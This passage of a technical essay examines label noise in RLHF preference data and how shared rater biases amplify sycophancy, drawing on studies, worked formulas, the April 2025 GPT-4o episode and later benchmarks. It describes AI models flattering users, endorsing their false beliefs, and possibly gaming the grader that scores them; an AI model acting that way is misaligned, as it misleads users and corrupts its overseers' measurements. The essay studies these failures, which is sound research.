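For both summaries and dialogue, when noise was below 30 percent, each 10-point increase in noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 percentage points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise, with a win rate above half, but at 50 percent noise it made the model worse.

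The formula helps explain this bend. A comparison with noise rate e is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, which is 16 percent at 30 percent noise, 4 percent at 40 and 1 percent at 45. If Gao and colleagues used every dialogue prompt in their training data, they had about 640,000 comparisons, worth about 6,400 clean ones at 45 percent noise. A developer with a much smaller dataset might see no benefit at that noise rate.

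*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested reward models instead of policies. The team swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a share of the comparisons in four public preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on the results. With 30 percent of labels swapped, the models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. The paper describes the datasets as extremely tolerant of noise.

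Reporting accuracy as a share of the best accuracy understates the damage from corrupted labels, because a model that guesses still gets half of all comparisons right. Suppose a reward model's best accuracy is 70 percent, about what InstructGPT's achieved. Guessing would keep 71 percent of that accuracy. A model that kept 95 percent would be right in 67 percent of comparisons, which is a small loss. The 79 percent result, from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, would mean an accuracy of 55 percent, only slightly better than chance.

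In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used labels that record both the direction and the strength of a preference, on a scale from −3 to +3. They replaced some labels with random draws from the seven levels and tested the resulting reward models on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench.

"Noise" means something different here, because a random label is often right by luck. When a random draw replaces a binary label, it reverses the preference only half the time, so randomizing half of all labels flips a quarter of them. On the seven-level scale, three draws in seven reverse a preference and one in seven turns it into a tie. Counting a tie as half an error gives the same conversion:

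| Labels randomized | Equivalent flip rate | Part of the lead that remains | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 75% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 25% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Afsharrad and colleagues say in their main text that performance with 25 percent of labels randomized matches the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench average fell by almost 4 points. Some of that drop may be chance. In another test, they moved labels up or down by one level, which can never reverse a preference. The RewardBench average was 0.808 with three-quarters of the labels moved and 0.846 with all of them moved, so the scores seem to vary by a few points for no clear reason. That test also suggests that mistakes about the strength of a preference do much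 less harm than mistakes about its direction.

On the common scale, the three experiments give broadly similar results. Damage is usually modest up to a flip rate of about 25 or 30 percent. In the ordinal experiment, half of the labels had to be random before RewardBench accuracy fell by 9 points, but that is only 25 percent noise as Gao and colleagues define it.

The studies still differ in their starting points, because Gao and colleagues began with no noise by definition, while the others added noise to human labels that already contained some. If 16 percent of the original labels were wrong, swapping 30 percent of all labels at random would raise the error rate to 36 percent. If 27 percent were wrong, the same swap would raise it to 41 percent.

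### Why accuracy can hold while the policy worsens

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, not on how large the gap is. Shen and colleagues found that as they swapped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent, as the formula implies, but most predictions still favoured the same response.

On one dataset, swapping 30 percent of the labels lowered the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model had been overconfident, and the noise happened to reduce its confidence, so a lower calibration error is not a sign of cleaner labels.

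Policy training, unlike an accuracy test, uses the size of the reward gap between A and B. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies those odds by nine. With 27 percent noise, the gap is 0.77 and the odds only about double.

Lowering λ would restore the effect, but it would also magnify the reward model's mistakes. Suppose those mistakes have a standard deviation of 0.2 per response. On a benchmark pair whose true scores are 3 units apart, the model will almost always choose correctly with or without the noise, so benchmark accuracy barely changes. But the policy's own responses to a prompt may be much more alike, with true scores that have a standard deviation of only 0.3. Noise at 27 percent shrinks these differences to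 less than half, while the mistakes stay the same size. The correlation between score and quality drops from 0.83 to 0.57, and picking the highest-scoring response improves quality by about a third less than it would without the noise.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in real training runs, although it wasn't a study of noise. The researchers compared several variants of DPO that use information about the strength of preferences. One variant predicted held-out preferences most accurately, beating the nearest baseline by about 8 percentage points. Another was less accurate, but its predicted gaps between responses tracked the strength of preferences better, and it produced better text. The researchers explain that accuracy counts weak and strong preferences equally, so a model can gain accuracy on weak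 ones at the expense of strong ones.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from noise with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither helped in general, and both sometimes made the results worse. A stronger penalty further weakens a signal that noise has already reduced.

### More votes or more comparisons

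A developer with a budget for 30,000 labels can collect three votes on each of 10,000 comparisons or one vote on each of 30,000. If random flips are the only problem, more comparisons are better under the formula. At a noise rate of 16 percent, the majority of three votes is wrong 6.9 percent of the time, so each comparison is worth 0.74 of a clean one. Three separate comparisons with one vote each are together worth 1.39 clean ones. At 27 percent, the figures are 0.41 and 0.63. At every noise rate, three separate comparisons are worth at least a third more than one comparison with three votes.

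Stiennon and colleagues usually collected more comparisons of OpenAI's summaries rather than more votes on each one, although taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. They estimated that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by 1.1 points. At that rate, tripling the comparisons would add about 1.7 points. Collecting three votes on each existing comparison would add only about 0.8, if better labels help as much as the formula suggests.

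The calculation assumes that a new comparison requires only the rater's time. If it also requires a long conversation with an expert, getting a second and third vote on an existing comparison may be cheaper than producing a new one.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing doubtful labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than omitting them. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with researchers didn't help either.

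A short calculation shows why weak raters can be worth keeping. Let s stand for 1 − 2e. The strength of the evidence from n equally good labels is proportional to n·s². Adding one label from a weaker rater, whose own value is t, changes this to

(n·s + t)² / (n + 1)

For large n, this is an improvement whenever t is more than half of s. If the other raters are wrong 16 percent of the time, s is 0.68, and a weaker rater's labels help as long as that rater is wrong less than 33 percent of the time. On the hardest comparisons, even OpenAI's least proficient raters disagreed with researchers only about 35 percent of the time, and the researchers were probably wrong in some of those cases.

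### Keeping only the clear cases

Developers could instead train only on comparisons with a clear winner. Gao and colleagues dropped the pairs that their large model scored as close. This didn't help against purely random flips, which are as common among clear cases as among close ones. With two other kinds of noise, in which errors are more likely when two responses have similar scores, dropping every pair with less than 80 percent confidence improved the policy at all noise rates, although it removed more than half of the data. Much stricter thresholds left too little data and hurt performance.

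This is a best case because the filter used the same model that defined the right answers. A developer with such a model could correct the labels instead of filtering them.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, used agreement among people as the filter. Their policies controlled a simulated two-legged figure rather than writing text, so the results may not carry over to conversation. Fifty people compared each pair of short videos and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. After removing pairs that most people could not judge, the researchers trained policies on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 chosen at random, or 100 with the lowest. In the results, a score of 1 matches a policy trained on the task's actual scoring formula:

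| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the clearest cases worked worse than training on a random selection for standing and walking, and about as well for running. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. A majority of 50 votes had already removed most random error, so the filter had little noise left to remove, and it also narrowed the range of examples.

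Agreement was also a poor guide to label quality later in training. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 between the first and last rounds of feedback. Yet after the last round, the policies trained on people's choices fell behind those trained on labels computed from the scoring formula, scoring 0.61 against 0.96 for standing. In the researchers' example of walking learned from human feedback, the figure is running, with both feet off the ground.

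### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer can give more weight to better raters instead of dropping labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. It alternates between estimating how reliable each rater is and inferring the true preference behind conflicting labels, then gives comparisons with a strong consensus more influence in training. They report better results than widely used training methods on alignment benchmarks.

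If raters make independent errors, the best weight for a vote is log((1 − e)/e), where e is that rater's error rate. Suppose Ana is wrong 10 percent of the time and two colleagues are each wrong 35 percent of the time. Ana's vote gets a weight of 2.20 and each colleague's gets 0.62, so her label wins when they both disagree with her, whereas a simple majority vote would choose theirs.

The method assumes that every comparison has a single true preference. If three of five raters always choose the shorter answer and the other two always choose the longer one, an algorithm that starts from the majority view will score the first three as perfectly reliable and the other two as always wrong. This treats a difference in taste as a difference in skill, and further rounds of estimation won't correct the error. The method also needs several raters per comparison, which most of the datasets described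 earlier don't have.

### The estimate of 39 percent noise in Anthropic's data

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 38.97 percent of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset may be noisy. If these were all random flips, the dataset would be worth less than 5 percent of the same number of clean comparisons. The estimate is close to the 37 percent rate at which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowdworkers.

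That resemblance is probably a coincidence. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. According to Gao and colleagues, the dataset has about 161,000 training comparisons, almost exactly half the number of samples. Pan and colleagues study reward models that judge one response at a time, so they seem to have split each comparison into two samples, with the winner labeled good and the loser labeled bad.

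Splitting each comparison into two separately labeled responses makes correct labels look wrong. When two good answers are compared, one has to lose, and a classifier given only the loser will probably call it good. Suppose all the labels are correct and each response faces a randomly chosen opponent. A response that is better than 70 percent of the others will win 70 percent of the time, so the best possible guess from the response alone will be wrong 30 percent of the time. Averaged over all responses, the best guess is wrong 25 percent of the time. If the two responses in a pair are usually close in quality, this figure rises towards 50 percent. Shen and colleagues found that the responses within Anthropic's pairs were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by AI.

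Cleanlab has its own rules for flagging a label, so these percentages don't predict exactly what it would find, but its results for other datasets fit the explanation. It flagged 47.77 percent of samples in a dataset of preferences between Reddit replies, compared with 1.4 to 6.1 percent in the three datasets for which Pan and colleagues used scores given to individual responses. The 39 percent therefore reflects the conversion from comparisons to single labels more than the work of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

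The paper's main contribution is a training method that ignores labels that conflict with those of similar responses. In the main experiment, the researchers tested it by flipping 20 percent of the labels in the three datasets with few flagged labels. On safety ratings, the method reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057. A policy trained with the improved reward model gained much less, giving safe answers to 74.5 percent of one benchmark's adversarial prompts, up from 72.7 percent with ordinary training.

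### What artificial flips leave out

Methods that look for conflicting labels work well on random flips, because a flipped label will usually differ from those of similar examples. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when noise follows a systematic pattern. If raters make the same mistake on most similar responses, the wrong labels will match each other, and the method may discard the few correct ones.

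Real errors also cluster on hard comparisons, as they did among OpenAI's raters. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of DPO in which the chance of a flipped label depends on the comparison. An average noise rate can obscure how many more labels the hard comparisons need. If the easy half of comparisons has 5 percent noise and the hard half has 35 percent, the average of 20 percent would suggest collecting 2.8 times as many labels as without noise. The easy half needs only 1.2 times as many, while the hard half needs 11 times as many.

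Gao and colleagues simulated errors that cluster on pairs of answers close in quality, and found that these did about as much harm as random flips at the same overall rate. But people can also find it hard to compare answers that differ widely in quality. For example, raters who don't check facts will often prefer a fluent answer with a false central claim to a plain, correct one, though the fluent answer may be far worse.

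Deliberate corruption can push labels toward one kind of answer, and this is the largest omission when corruption is modeled as random noise. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a correct answer without links to a weaker answer with broken ones. If coin flips replace 20 percent of the labels, the correct answer's share falls to 58 percent, which is still a majority. If the same 20 percent instead come from raters who always choose the answer with links, the correct answer's share falls to 48 percent and the weaker answer wins. Training a policy on these labels could amplify the preference for links.

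The experiment by Gao and colleagues could not have detected such an error. They trained a large model on human preferences, then used it both to define the right answers and to evaluate the trained policies, so any bias it had picked up from raters counted as quality.

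## How biases that raters share grow during training

If raters slightly prefer agreement, links or confident answers, the reward model learns to give such responses slightly higher scores. The policy then trains on those scores over a very large number of responses, so a slight difference in reward can become a large difference in behavior.

### The best policy under a penalty

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) the probability that the policy does. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence:

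Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Since r(y) equals λ log e^(r(y)/λ), the two sums combine into one:

−λ Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ))]

Let Z be the total of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution, π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, and the expression becomes

λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. It contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero when the policy is π*, so π* is the best policy. This policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/λ), up to the constant Z.

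Suppose a user states an opinion, and the starting model agrees with it 10 percent of the time and questions it 90 percent of the time. When the two replies are otherwise equally good, raters choose the agreeable one in 55 percent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward advantage of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The result depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Increase in the odds of agreement | Frequency of agreement, starting from 10% |
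|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2-fold | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7-fold | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4-fold | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55-fold | 86% |
| 0.03 | about 800-fold | 99% |

With λ at 0.05, a policy trained on ratings from nearly indifferent raters agrees with the user 86 percent of the time. Reaching that rate requires a KL divergence of only about 1.6, whereas Ziegler and colleagues let their policies for continuing fiction reach 6 and 10.

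Suppose instead that the questioning reply is better. Random flips usually only shrink its lead, but a shared bias can reverse it, and training magnifies the difference. If raters choose the questioning reply 55 percent of the time despite random flips, the best policy with λ at 0.05 agrees with the user only 0.2 percent of the time. If a shared preference for agreement leads raters to choose the questioning reply 45 percent of the time, the best policy agrees 86 percent of the time.

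The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, that nothing else about the two replies affects their reward, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training may stop well short of the optimum. When Ziegler and colleagues used a reward whose best policy they could calculate, their trained policies were still clearly worse than that policy after 2 million continuations, although longer training closed most of the gap. With Anthropic's λ of 0.001, the formula would raise the odds of agreement by a factor of e^200, so the length of training is the main limit on the change in such a project.

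### When training makes a model more sycophantic

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to affirm a user's view even when the view is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the best policy derived above to work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy. Their general condition is that, for prompts in which the user holds a false belief, training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement and e^(r/λ) have a positive covariance among the starting model's own responses.

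If each response either agrees or doesn't, the change in the frequency of agreement is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting frequency, m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over the others. In the example with λ at 0.05, p is 0.1, m₁ is 55, m₀ is 1 and Z is 6.4, so agreement rises by 76 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, but agreement can still grow if λ is small. In the example, it would rise from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. Shapira and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of a small p(1 − p) for small λ when they write that it effectively eliminates the amplification.

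When optimization is weak (large λ), e^(r/λ) is nearly linear in r, so agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. To connect this gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues compute the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in every pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one, then average them. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive.

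Agreement can win most votes even when the average of its log-odds is negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of these comparisons, but the average of the log-odds is −0.09, so the simple condition predicts that training will make agreement rarer. That prediction holds here only if the penalty λ is above about 10. At 1 or below, training makes the bad tenth rarer and the rest more common, so agreement increases overall. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few high-reward responses can reverse the direction under strong optimization. In this example, ordinary responses also reverse it, even when the penalty is far stronger than developers normally use.

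Real preferences won't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the researchers also prove a weaker result, which requires the raters' bias to exceed a margin that grows with the reward model's errors. This margin is large compared with small biases. If all preference probabilities are between 10 and 90 percent and the reward model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the margin is 0.22, so the theorem can't guarantee that a bias of 0.20 produces a reward gap, though there may still be one.

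Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it. If they are right, Anthropic's 2022 method, in which crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages, is riskier than having someone else judge them, and users' thumbs-up clicks carry the same risk.

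Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They prove that, with the right amount, this gives the policy closest to the ordinary trained one among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. The amount is λ log(m₁/m₀), which in the example is 0.20, equal to the advantage that the raters' bias created. The method does not reduce any sycophancy already in the starting model. It also requires a program that can recognize both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy in training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. They did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

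To measure how often the reward gap occurs, they had a language model answer factual questions that included a user's mistaken suggestion. For each question, it wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored these with public reward models, and the endorsing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then selected the highest-scoring of N ordinary responses to each prompt. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

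The experiments confirm that a reward gap measured on one set of responses predicts the effect of selection on another, but they start with reward models that were already trained, so they don't show that raters caused the gap. The gap could also arise because a reward model can't identify the right answer and scores a confident endorsement higher. For most prompts, the correction received the higher reward.

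Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses can amplify even a tiny bias, because only the order of the scores matters. If 10 percent of responses express agreement and always score slightly higher than otherwise equal responses, choosing the best of 16 raises their share to 81 percent, whether the advantage is 0.2 or 0.002. In practice, other differences between responses would usually outweigh such a small advantage. Bai and colleagues most often sampled 16 responses when they collected data this way.

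### Copied sentences and broken links

OpenAI's first summarization project produced an early example of a model that seems to have learned a shortcut its raters used. Ziegler and colleagues trained the model on 60,000 human choices between summaries. It copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. At least two of three raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles.

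Copying helps make summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers don't think accuracy explains why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, so they suspected some raters of checking mainly for copying. Length or detail may also have contributed, since in one example from the paper the copied summary has 50 words and the human one 27.

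The same paper allows a rough check of the formula. The original model began its summaries of Reddit posts with the post's first three words 1.3 percent of the time, and the trained model did so 28.3 percent of the time. For news articles, the figure rose from 10.4 to 77.6 percent. In both cases, the odds increased 30-fold. With the researchers' λ values of 0.03 and 0.1, this requires reward advantages of only 0.10 and 0.34, on a scale where rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The true advantages may have been larger, because the policies may not have reached the optimum and the researchers kept retraining the reward model during training.

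Copying also depended heavily on the starting model. When Ziegler and colleagues began with a model already trained on human-written summaries, it copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time for posts and 30 percent for articles after the same kind of training.

Anthropic's 2022 project gives clearer evidence of a bias in the raters, but less evidence of its effect on the policy. Bai and colleagues mention their raters' preference for broken links only in passing and don't say how common it was. Their reward models made related mistakes. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one model was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In one comparison, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the answer that scored higher, the assistant claims to have searched Google and says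 there are 270 electors in all, when there are 538.

The researchers had written that answer themselves, and the reward model had trained only on text from language models. The unfamiliar text may therefore explain the mistake as well as raters' tastes do. Training on the same raters' choices improved the larger policies' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. So even if raters share a weakness for plausible falsehoods, training on their choices can still make a model more honest overall.

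Bai and colleagues used a good test for some errors in the reward. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy on one model's scores and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy higher. That divergence reveals errors peculiar to one half of the data. If raters favored broken links in both halves, both reward models would learn to score them highly, and the test would not detect the error.

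### How strongly preference data reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a bias towards agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It was right 71.3 percent of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

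Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. The largest effect of any single feature was about 6 percentage points, meaning that raters would choose a response with that feature about 56 percent of the time, all else equal. So the 55 percent in the worked example is a realistic size for such a bias. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, which favors a truthful answer over an agreeable one when the user is wrong.

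Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive responses that endorsed the mistake. Raters usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but did so less often as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and weren't the users who supposedly held the misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on human preferences, scored the endorsement above an explained correction for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions, and above a bare correction for 95 percent of all misconceptions. The second figure is weak evidence that the model favored agreement, because the endorsements were also detailed and the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

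Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor feedback to whether the user liked a text. Selected responses were consistently less sycophantic when the reward model was first given a request for truthful answers, so the standard version sometimes failed to favor more honest responses.

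Agreement isn't always a fault, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases where it is. The researchers, at Meta, graded how agreeable responses were in three datasets and whether the user's claims were valid. One of the datasets, Chatbot Arena, contains votes from users of a public website that compares models. The last column below is calculated from their figures:

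| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable response, when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters' preference for the more agreeable response was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, that response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14 to 15 percentage points in the first two datasets. For invalid moral claims, the margin was 3 points in Anthropic's data and 23 in Chatbot Arena, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable response. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter.

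A weak preference in the data may still have a strong effect after training. The researchers note that rewarding agreement with valid claims could teach a model to agree in general. They did not train a model on the three datasets, so the size of that effect is unknown. The 59 percent figure overstates the preference for agreement itself because, unlike the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, it doesn't try to control for the responses' other qualities.

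### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the first of its two posts on the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In the later post, which describes the added reward signal, OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

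OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the clicks, which would show how much they contributed. But the company's account fits the formula, in which the policy depends on the total reward. If a strong signal penalizes flattery by 0.3 and clicks reward it by 0.2, training reduces flattery. If other changes halve the penalty to 0.15, the same clicks outweigh the penalty and training increases flattery.

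Results from OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good before the release, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. The trial with users relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the new reward signal, so it was not an independent check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

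The update reached all users on April 25. By April 27, OpenAI had seen problems that led it to change the model's standing instructions, and it began restoring the previous version on April 28. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback in training.

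OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company added a sycophancy penalty to the reward for its next major model, based on scores for responses to realistic conversations. Shapira and colleagues later proposed a similar method. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, part of that improvement could come from the model learning to score well with that particular grader. Early measurements on real traffic are better evidence, and they showed that sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users.

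### Sycophancy in later models

*FIGS* (2026), which tests eight current systems in longer conversations, reports that sycophancy persists and varies widely between models. Grok 4.6 failed in 26 percent of sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64 percent. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failure rate to 3 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 7 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the models then more often withheld support that users deserved. Gemini's failure rate in such cases rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent, so a crude penalty on agreement would cause other failures.

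Newer models aren't steadily more or less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 generation, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found evidence that users don't always reward more flattery. In their experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and donations, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's initial leaning. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. There may be a level of agreement that users like best, and current models may be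 near it. If so, a policy trained on users' ratings could settle at that level, whereas the worked example assumes a constant reward for agreement.

### Whether raters are the cause

A sycophantic model doesn't have to have learned the habit from raters. It could have picked it up from its pre-training text, from the example responses it imitated, or from a reward that involved no human judgment. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. The tests record how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, sides with the user's opinion, and flatters or avoids challenging users who want advice:

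| Test | Model | After pre-training | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
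| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids challenge | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Every model's score before this training was already at least 92 percent of its score afterwards. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

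The 92 percent figure understates the importance of preference training in some cases. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score 50 percent, and scores near 100 have little room to rise. Tülu 3's increase from 84.8 to 92.0 percent doubled its odds of siding with the user, and the same change in odds would take a model from 10 to 19 percent. But preference training also made Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 less likely to abandon a correct answer, so it did not consistently increase or decrease deference to users.

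Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for text that activates the models' internal representation of sycophancy. Imitation examples and preference data activated it to a similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many imitation examples. The number of examples is a poor measure of their influence, because preference training works on the difference between two responses, and in all three models the chosen responses activated the representation more than the rejected ones. Many of the imitation examples also came from larger AI models that had undergone preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters' tastes could have entered this way, which their method can't trace.

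Other rewards can have the same effect. The largest late increase in the table, OLMo 3's 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from training with automatically checked answers and no raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, using rubrics for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these rubrics rewarded agreement, and one favored avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained to suppress them. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. Training therefore amplified the bias, but far less than the best-policy formula allows, even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to encourage sycophancy.

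The starting model and the reward can both contribute to a habit, since the best policy multiplies one by the other. A bias in the reward can't amplify a habit that the starting model never shows, and it needs to add little to one that is already common. The starting model probably doesn't explain the sudden change in the GPT-4o update, because the previous version had behaved better, but the effects of the several changes to its training haven't been separated. To isolate the raters' part, a developer could train copies of one starting model on the same pairs of responses, some with labels from the people who wrote the prompts and others with labels from independent raters who check facts. Any difference in sycophancy beyond the usual variation between training runs would then come from the labels.
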